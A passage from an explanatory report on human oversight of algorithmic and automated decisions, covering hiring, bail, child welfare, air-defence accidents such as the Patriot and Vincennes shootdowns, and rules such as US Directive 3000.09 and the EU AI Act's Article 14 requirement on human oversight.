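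The study also followed applicants whom a manager passed over at first but hired in a later month. Applicants rated green who were passed over for a red stayed 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed 12 percent longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4 percent longer, a difference that could be due to chance. If the managers had known something important about the people they preferred, those people should have stayed longer. But applicants who still want a job a month or more later may be keener than most, which would make the test's preferred candidates look better than they were.

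Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Data from the six firms that recorded workers' output per hour provided no evidence that managers were accepting shorter service in exchange for higher productivity. The managers had little opportunity to learn, since they generally did not supervise the people they hired. A manager who works with new staff every day might judge better when to overrule the test, particularly in skilled jobs where a questionnaire is less informative.

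### Judges who override a bail algorithm

A bail judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 decisions by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant separately on the risk of a new arrest and the risk of missing a court date, and recommended release or detention. By law, the judges could consider only these two risks, which the paper groups together as "misconduct".

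The algorithm recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases, and judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations. They also overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release. In total, they overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases.

To judge these overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges by shift, so defendants arrested at about the same time got a judge more or less by chance. Some judges released over 95 percent of defendants and others little more than 70 percent. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the 62 points, and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes would be missing because nobody would be in jail. From this line, they estimated that the misconduct rate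 would have been 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone.

They repeated the calculation for defendants below various risk scores. For example, the algorithm would release just over 80 percent of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate among them was 13.8 percent. This provides a fair comparison for a judge with the same release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

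If 17 percent of the people this judge released had committed misconduct, the judge's choices would have been 3.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm's. Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but releases more people than it recommends would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

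The court's totals also support the surprising comparison with random release. Of every 100 defendants, judges released 83, and about 13 of those missed court or were arrested again. If releasing all 100 would have raised that number to nearly 15, only about 9 percent of those jailed would have done either, compared with 16 percent of those released. However, the estimate for releasing everyone has a standard error of 1 point, so the true figure for those jailed could be anywhere from zero to about 20 percent. The evidence that judges did worse than the algorithm is stronger, since the 2.4-point difference is nearly five times its standard error.

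About 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They did not override it less often than the other judges, and they did not differ in experience or political party. Former police officers were less likely to be in this group, which was the only clear difference. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half (a correlation of 0.64), so luck doesn't explain the variation between them.

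Both groups of judges used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way, but they used other information differently. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the algorithm considered, while the worse judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which is only weakly related to risk. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

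Judges might have had aims other than reducing misconduct, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society. Judges who did better than the algorithm also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so the other judges were not simply giving up accuracy for fairness.

The judges in this court had little chance to learn about defendants. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report, and hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. Longer hearings might give judges more useful information, or more irrelevant details to react to.

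### Child-welfare staff and a faulty score

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, dealt much better with an algorithm's errors. Call workers at the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, an algorithm has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as the family's earlier contact with child welfare and the adults' criminal history. The county later discovered a fault that had replaced some of these records with zeros, so workers had been seeing wrong scores for some families.

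De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the ones workers had seen. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30 percent of the other reports in that range. If they had followed the displayed score alone, they would have investigated all reports with the same score equally often.

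Many of these investigations were justified. Among the families investigated, the county offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. Workers were less consistent at noticing scores that were too high, and they investigated fewer of these reports only in the highest range.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they had other information. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the correct values in the family's records. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the algorithm existed. Workers who start after its introduction may never get practice making them without it.

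The workers saw a score without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a list of the facts behind the score might have revealed the fault. But it might also have led workers to think they didn't need to check the records.

However, the fault deleted signs of past trouble, so it did not affect families at random, and those with scores that were too low may have raised concerns that even the corrected score missed. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reanalysed 10,946 reports, accounting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. Families with scores that were too low were still more likely to face an investigation and more likely to need help. This supports the view that workers used other information well, but it doesn't measure their catch rate, because nobody knows how many at-risk children were in families the county did not investigate.

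The algorithm appears to have helped the workers too. The share of investigations that led to services for the family rose from 14 to 17 percent after its introduction. The workers' judgment also kept racial differences in investigation rates smaller than following the algorithm's scores alone would have. Workers investigated 62 percent of reports involving Black children and 53 percent of the rest. Automatically investigating the same number of reports, starting with the highest scores, would have made these figures 66 and 51 percent. The smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the workers' decisions were more accurate.

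### When disagreeing has a cost

The system flagged a report if the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher. Call workers were less free to disagree about flagged reports, because they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one. They still investigated only 66 percent of all flagged reports, and 57 percent of those flagged by mistake because of the fault.

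Fogliato and colleagues found signs that the need for approval discouraged some useful overrides. Workers investigated wrongly flagged reports more often than similar reports without a flag, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such reports, too few for a firm conclusion. Workers seem to have recognised some of the wrong flags but followed others that they might have ignored if they had been free to decide alone.

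A recommendation can also make one decision safer for the person who makes it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendations changed the consequences judges faced for certain decisions. For example, a judge may expect more blame for a later crime after releasing someone against a recommendation than after following one.

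*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports a similar effect from public pressure. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so the higher stakes made these judges follow the algorithm more often without making them better at deciding when to trust it.

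None of these studies randomly assigned some staff to review every decision and others to step in only when they chose. Zalando's experiments come closest, but they measured the effect of removing the right to override. Its managers left about 93 percent of prices alone, presumably because they usually had nothing to add. If they had to approve those prices too, they would either change more prices they knew little about or approve most of them without much thought.

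At Zalando, changes proposed by category managers must be approved by other managers before they take effect. These managers approve the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discount suits each country and do not examine individual prices. Requiring approval therefore does not ensure that someone reviews each decision.

### Older algorithms and newer AI

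Most of these systems are simple and predate 2025. The bail algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and prior arrests, and the hiring test sorts applicants into three colour-coded groups. Angelova and colleagues found that the bail scores still predicted misconduct about as well as a more advanced machine-learning model.

The bigger difference is that the older systems could not use the notes an officer adds to a bail report or what a caller tells a child-welfare hotline. A current AI model could use both, which would remove part of the staff's advantage. Staff would still know things that nobody had written down, but they might find fewer good reasons to override the model.

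Field studies from 2026, including the one of radiologists and an AI that detects blood clots, are only beginning to address this. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of child-welfare staff discussing cases with the help of an algorithm. The staff disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. With these staff, an algorithm that made its worst mistakes in the mid-range would therefore do less harm than one that wrongly gave extreme scores.

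### Useful information and noise

The studies differ too much to support a single estimate of how overrides affect performance, but most identify circumstances in which overrides did better or worse.

| Setting | Overrides that helped | Overrides that did harm or showed no benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Car parts | Growing products | Mature and declining products |
| Fashion prices | Changes with good predicted margins | Changes with poor predicted margins |
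| Sales forecasts | Large changes and reductions | Small changes and many increases |
| Hiring | None identified | Choosing lower-rated applicants |
| Bail | Those of the best tenth of judges | Those of most other judges |
| Child welfare | Investigating families whose scores were too low | Possibly, following a flag shown by mistake |

Good overrides usually drew on something relevant that the algorithm lacked, such as a new fashion trend, a defendant's drug problem or a family record that the fault had deleted. But extra information was not enough, since all the judges received the same kind of report and most still made worse decisions than the algorithm. They needed to know which of the extra facts predicted misconduct and how much weight to give them, and they could rarely find out. A judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved, and a recruiter who doesn't supervise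 new staff may not hear that one of them left after a month.

Organisations can often tell in advance which overrides are likely to help. Zalando's software predicted this from profit margins, the car parts retailer could use a product's age, and the judges' early results partly predicted their later ones. An employer could therefore let people override freely where they have a good record and ask for a second opinion elsewhere. It could keep that record up to date by blocking a small random share of overrides and comparing the results. This is easy with retail prices, but in bail or child protection, blocking an override at random could leave someone in jail or a child in danger. Researchers in those fields will have to keep relying on the chance assignment of cases and on accidents such as the software fault in Allegheny County.

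## Accidents, combat and military exercises

Accident inquiries examine a few disastrous decisions, sometimes minute by minute, whereas court and company records cover thousands of routine ones. Inquiries show how oversight fails under pressure and how much harm can follow, but not how often oversight succeeds. If crews stopped 98 of every 100 mistaken launches, inquiries would examine only the other two.

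Inquiries may also focus on the people nearest to the accident. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, examines the official report on the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The 153-page report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed the combat system. Ding traces this and other military accidents to software decisions that developers made years earlier.

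### The Patriot deaths of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to destroy them. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves the launch. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator vetoes the launch.

Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where misidentifying objects is more likely, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. The Army came to trust it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

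Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both men in the Tornado died.

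The crew's query was not an independent check on the computer's classification, because the computer already used the lack of a reply as one sign that an object was a missile. The radiologists who double-counted a shadow on an X-ray had a similar problem.

The battery's operating mode is less clear. Hawley blames both of the war's fatal shootings on the Army's reliance on automatic mode, but the Ministry of Defence describes this launch as the crew's decision. The ministry also calls the battery "autonomous", meaning that the battery had no direct link to its headquarters.

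The inquiry found many contributory causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have had.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
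- The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.

If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had little reason to wait. They were paying attention, though they had no information beyond what the computer had.

After this accident, commanders wanted an additional check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley recounts that the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile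 to intercept, its missile homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The step that commanders had added to prevent a mistaken launch therefore caused one. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair because the evidence that the track was false was much easier to see afterwards.

### Two wrong launches out of eleven

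The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. None of the nine did any damage. Counting the two friendly aircraft they shot down, Patriots made 11 engagements, of which 18 percent were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so Patriots shot down only about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

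Even a tiny error rate per flight can make a large share of launches wrong when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. If the computer mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. Crews who had learned to trust the software were poorly prepared for these errors. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

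More human control can also lead to deaths. After the second shooting, the Air Force banned Patriot crews from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the Patriots to stop, so nobody found out what harm the rule would have done.

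In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud because of a software timing error, and the missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The two mistaken launches in 2003 killed three people. A review that prevented both mistaken launches but delayed one necessary launch could therefore have led to more deaths than it prevented, if the incoming missile had hit a crowded building.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

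Unlike the Patriot crews, who acted on wrong classifications, the crew of the Vincennes had largely accurate data and misread it. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew told the captain that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), the decision to fire came four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

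Official investigators emphasised stress and "scenario fulfilment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the evidence to fit. Ding gives more weight to the display, which showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. During a battle, operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project, had argued for an indicator of the change in altitude. His managers objected that the screen had little space and that operators might get too much information.

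Confusion over track numbers may also have contributed. According to a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received the altitude of the Navy aircraft, which really was descending. Ding considers this possible but unproven, and notes that an alert about the number change could have prevented the confusion.

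Another American ship, the USS Sides, received the same radar data. Bode and Watts report that its captain held his fire because the aircraft did not behave like a fighter. People could therefore interpret the data correctly, though the Vincennes was in a gun battle and its crew was under more pressure.

The year before, the captain of the USS Stark had decided not to engage an Iraqi jet, which then hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States responded by giving captains more freedom to fire. A rule about human control has to allow for both the Stark's error of holding fire and the Vincennes's error of firing, but someone who studied only one of these incidents might guard against only that error.

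Aegis measured the airliner's altitude correctly, but it could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to make that judgment. The crew did not overrule a correct decision by the system, and we also cannot conclude that Aegis would not have shot down the airliner if it had acted alone.

### Warnings from tests and exercises

Tests had revealed some of the Patriot's faults long before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Ding cites evidence that testers had found the Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. The Army neither corrected this fault nor taught operators about it. Human reviewers can't reliably compensate for a known fault if nobody tells them about it.

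Exercises can also make oversight look better than it is. A US government review found that crews in Aegis trials could often predict the timing, direction and type of an attack. Threats came from a predictable area, for example, and crews noticed other aircraft leaving just before a test began. Real operators may watch for days without seeing a threat. A general in charge of Patriot training described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Crews who know an attack is about to begin avoid most of the boredom, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would notice one without warning.

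Hawley had warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience. In 2017 he wrote that tests of new Patriot software still produced incidents like those in Iraq, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

### A lone monitor in a test car

Civilians who monitor automated systems face the same boredom. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path.

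The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A second person might have been watching the road, although Skitka's experiment with pairs gives reason to doubt that two people always notice more than one. The driver had full authority over the car and could have braked at any time, but she was not paying enough attention to do so.

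### How operators' role has shrunk

Bode and Watts argue that such failures reflect a long-term change in the operators' role, from controlling the weapons to watching them, as designers automated more of the work. Operators formally kept the final decision but often lacked the time, information or understanding to make it properly. Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated, and examined several accidents in detail.

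A rule that operators must get authorisation before firing can fail when they cannot reach their superiors in time. In January 2020, a missile crew on high alert in Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. According to the Iranian account, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired without authorisation after trying and failing to reach superiors.

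Bode and Watts use response times as one measure of how much control people can have. The table lists some of the reported times alongside those from two of the accidents.

| System or accident | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Several short-range systems | About 6 seconds | From detection to firing, in automatic mode |
| Tor-M1, the type used in Iran | As little as 8 seconds | From identifying a target to launch |
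| S-400, a Russian long-range system | 9 to 10 seconds | Reported response time |
| Patriot crew and the Tornado | About 1 minute | Time the crew had to decide |
| USS Vincennes | About 4 minutes | From first appearance on radar to the decision to fire |

The first three figures show how fast the machines can act, and a commander may be able to give operators more time. Still, nobody can investigate an unusual target in six seconds. Even several minutes may not be enough if the display is confusing and the crew expects an attack, as the Vincennes incident shows.

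Bode and Watts argue that to control a particular attack, an operator must understand how the system chooses targets and what its weaknesses are, know the surrounding situation, and be able to question the system's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and the authority not to fire, but they had been taught to trust the system and could not see the wider airspace.

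The study is better evidence of what the machines can do than of how people normally use them. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' advertising, and crews' operating rules are often secret. A system that can fire automatically may be used mostly in manual mode. The accidents they examined were also cases where something went wrong, so their claim that human control has often become "meaningless" may not hold for routine operations.

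The main reply to these criticisms is that defence against fast missiles leaves no time for human approval. Hawley, who shares many of the criticisms, agrees that ballistic missile defence is too fast and complex for people to take part directly, and writes that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who supervised each launch too closely. People can still exercise control by deciding beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and what it may fire at.

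This argument is good for a ship facing a salvo of missiles with few friendly aircraft nearby, but weaker for a battery that must pick out nine missiles among 41,000 friendly flights. The Defense Science Board similarly found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. How much human approval a weapon needs therefore depends on the mix of missiles and friendly aircraft in the sky, and commanders may have to change the level of approval during a war.

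### AI-assisted targeting

By 2026 the debate also covered software that suggests targets for people to attack. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that AI has significantly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran. Most of the software helps people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Drones still need a lot of pilot involvement. Faster strikes alone do not show that people are checking targets less carefully, because the software may save time on other work, such as searching through images.

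Critics suspect that human checks on AI targeting have suffered. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of the US Congress at a hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the time or information to challenge the software. Her claims are testimony rather than the findings of an inquiry, and they do not establish how many of those minutes people spend on checking.

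The number of targets matters as much as the speed of each decision. Ten analysts working 12-hour shifts can spend 72 minutes on each of 100 proposed targets, but only about seven on each of 1,000. To judge how well they reviewed the proposals, an investigator would also need to know how many they rejected and how many of those rejections were right.

Military exercises raise a similar measurement problem. In the US Air Force's DASH exercises, officers plan operations with the help of AI software. Comparing how long the software takes to produce a plan with how long a human team takes to reach a decision is fair only if the software's time includes the time officers spend reading and approving the plan.

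People also make fatal or nearly fatal mistakes without any machine to mislead them. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorised his soldiers to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions might have helped, but he still wants people to make the decision in close ground combat, where they must judge intent from confusing scenes.

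Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the sky. The Patriot accidents are a reason for caution even there, because the sky over Iraq was crowded with friendly aircraft and the computer misidentified one of them as a missile.

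## What the evidence means for rules that require human control

Rules on human control rarely require a person to approve everything a machine does. US policy permits some weapons that nobody supervises once they are active, and the European Union's AI Act mostly requires that a person can step in. Much of the evidence on human review is about approval, so it applies directly to only a few of these rules.

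### What the main rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to build weapons that let people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", but it sorts weapons into categories that differ in how much control people have.

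| Category | What the operator does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the targets, which the weapon may then track and hit by itself | Approval of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches the weapon and can stop an attack | Veto |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon, which then selects and attacks targets | Neither, once the weapon is active |

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* matches these categories to the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Even when an operator must approve targets, they may select a whole formation of enemy tanks at once, though not every tank of a certain model.

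People can also exercise their judgment before a weapon is active. A commander may assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In 2021 even a colonel who worked on defences against drones wrongly said that policy required a person to authorise the engagement, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

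Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against very fast or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. This exemption appears to cover much of what Patriot and Aegis do, although exempt systems must still meet the directive's standards for design and testing. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

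The directive's wording may change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days of 5 June and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that people can control, and it defines control as the ability to monitor and correct a system. This definition is closer to letting a person veto a machine's action than to requiring a person to approve it.

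Congress may put the current phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill from June 2026 that would require such judgment. But the bill does not specify what that would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Allies' wording is no more exact. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy on "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

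Governments have not yet agreed on an international rule. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. They did not commit to making it binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision therefore does not require human approval or a human veto. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on limits, but the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

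Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article requires makers to make a veto and an override possible, but it does not require anyone to check each output. The Act does not cover military systems.

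Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from this duty if it would be disproportionate. The duties in Article 14 were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometric identification.

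Because both people must confirm a match, either can reject it. As in the earlier example with two reviewers, this prevents more false matches but also rejects more true ones. The duty therefore makes sense where a wrongful arrest is much worse than a missed suspect. It helps less if the same lookalikes fool both reviewers.

### Why pressing a button is not control

Many campaigners and governments want rules that guarantee "meaningful human control" of weapons. Three days before the Geneva decision, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve such control.

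Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, tried to give the term some content for delegates to the UN talks. They start from two premises. A machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. They then list what control depends on:

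- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings.
- A person starts the process while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention is possible.
- People are accountable for what happens.

None of these conditions requires a person to approve each shot. Roff and Moyes even accept that another system, rather than a person, may have to intervene when events move too fast.

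An officer who approves 40 strikes in a row, looking at a map reference for five seconds each time, has little control over any of them. Suppose another officer spends an hour studying a radar station, confirms that no civilians are nearby, and launches a weapon that can attack only that station, and only within the next 20 minutes. That officer knows what the weapon will hit and why, despite never approving the final shot.

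The conditions are more useful for finding faults in a system than for deciding whether it is lawful. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, could refuse to fire but lacked accurate information about the surroundings. But each condition is a matter of degree, and Roff and Moyes regard the choice of a minimum as political, so two governments could accept all the conditions and still disagree about whether a weapon is lawful.

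The US directive requires several of the same things, including readable displays, trained operators and limits on time and area, yet it permits weapons that many campaigners want to ban. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing such weapons and missed a chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 version. People also disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

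### The performance argument

Some people oppose mandatory review because of its effect on performance. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Mandatory review makes a team slower or less accurate than the machine alone.
2. Speed and accuracy decide who survives or wins.
3. Therefore, mandatory review costs lives or loses battles.

The argument also depends on people letting the machine act alone if no rule prevented it, and on the machine then performing as well as it did in tests.

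Human review almost always takes time, but its effect on accuracy depends on the task. In the pooled experiments, teams did worse on average than the better of the person or the machine working alone. But people improved on the machine's results when they had information the machine lacked, as the child-welfare workers did when the software showed wrong scores.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Suppose human review of 1,000 possible engagements causes an air-defence system to miss 20 more hostile drones, but stops it from shooting down one airliner with 290 people on board. If each missed drone kills two people on average, review leads to 40 deaths and prevents 290. If each kills 20, it leads to 400. In both cases, a study that counted only correct decisions would find 19 fewer with review. Most experiments are too small to provide the numbers for this calculation.

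Results for approval do not carry over to a veto, because approval can delay every action, including the correct ones. A veto adds no delay if the operator can object while the machine is getting ready. For example, if a launcher needs eight seconds to turn and aim, the operator can use that time to stop it. Waiting for consent after it has aimed would add several seconds to every shot.

A veto has a different weakness from required approval, because an inattentive operator lets everything through. The experiments with several drones did not show that either arrangement was better in general. A rule like Article 14 mostly requires that people have the power to intervene, so an experiment in which required approval made operators miss targets is not evidence against it. In the study of coding agents, testers approved most dangerous commands, but that cannot show how many they would have vetoed.

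It may also be wrong to assume that the machine would otherwise act alone, because a commander might refuse to use a weapon that nobody can stop. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, people chose a statistical model more often when they could change its estimates, although their changes made the estimates slightly worse. A right to intervene could similarly persuade commanders to use a good system, which could improve overall performance even if they sometimes intervene when they should not.

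### When speed decides the outcome

Speed matters most in defence against missiles and large groups of drones. If 30 drones arrive within a minute, an operator who needs six seconds per approval can approve fire on only ten. In such cases, performance is a good argument against requiring approval for each target, but not against the US directive, which permits supervised weapons to fire without approval.

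Human review may take up only a small part of a slow operation. If officers need four hours to plan an attack on a bridge, a five-minute check adds about 2 percent. If AI cuts the planning to five minutes, the same check doubles the total. Officers will therefore feel more pressure to drop the check as AI speeds up everything else. Keeping it does no harm when the target is a bridge, but a mobile missile launcher may move during those five minutes.

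An opponent who drops human review could act faster, and this is the best reason to worry about rules that bind only one side. But the seconds saved matter only where they change the result, and a faster system that often attacks the wrong targets wastes weapons and may kill its own side's troops.

### Machines that face an enemy

A test shows how often a machine is right under the test's conditions. In war, an enemy looks for conditions in which the machine is wrong and tries to recreate them. Every copy of the software may have the same weakness, so a trick that works once could work many times.

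The US directive lists jamming, false signals and decoys among the causes of failure, and requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could weaken such safeguards. He fears that adversaries could manipulate hastily introduced weapons into hitting friendly troops or civilians, and that allied countries would then restrict US access to bases and airspace.

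Human review that lowers accuracy in tests can raise it when an enemy uses decoys. The reviewer in the earlier examples catches 50 percent of the machine's errors and wrongly overrides 4 percent of its correct decisions. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time in tests, review loses about 35 correct decisions per 1,000. If decoys reduce the machine's accuracy to 80 percent, the same reviewer adds 68 correct decisions per 1,000. Review would raise average accuracy if the machine faced such decoys in more than about a third of its decisions.

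That calculation assumes that the decoys do not fool the reviewer too. Reviewers who see only the machine's output are likely to share its mistakes. A second source of information, such as a camera or a list of civilian flights, would make them much more useful. Commanders could also require approval only when they detect jamming, which would keep the system fast the rest of the time, but they may not notice a good deception.

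The performance argument is therefore sound against a rule that requires people to approve every shot at fast and numerous threats, when few friendly aircraft are nearby and the system has proved effective against the enemy's tactics. It is much weaker against a rule that requires only that people be able to veto a shot, or one that asks them to choose the targets of slower attacks.

### Reasons that do not depend on performance

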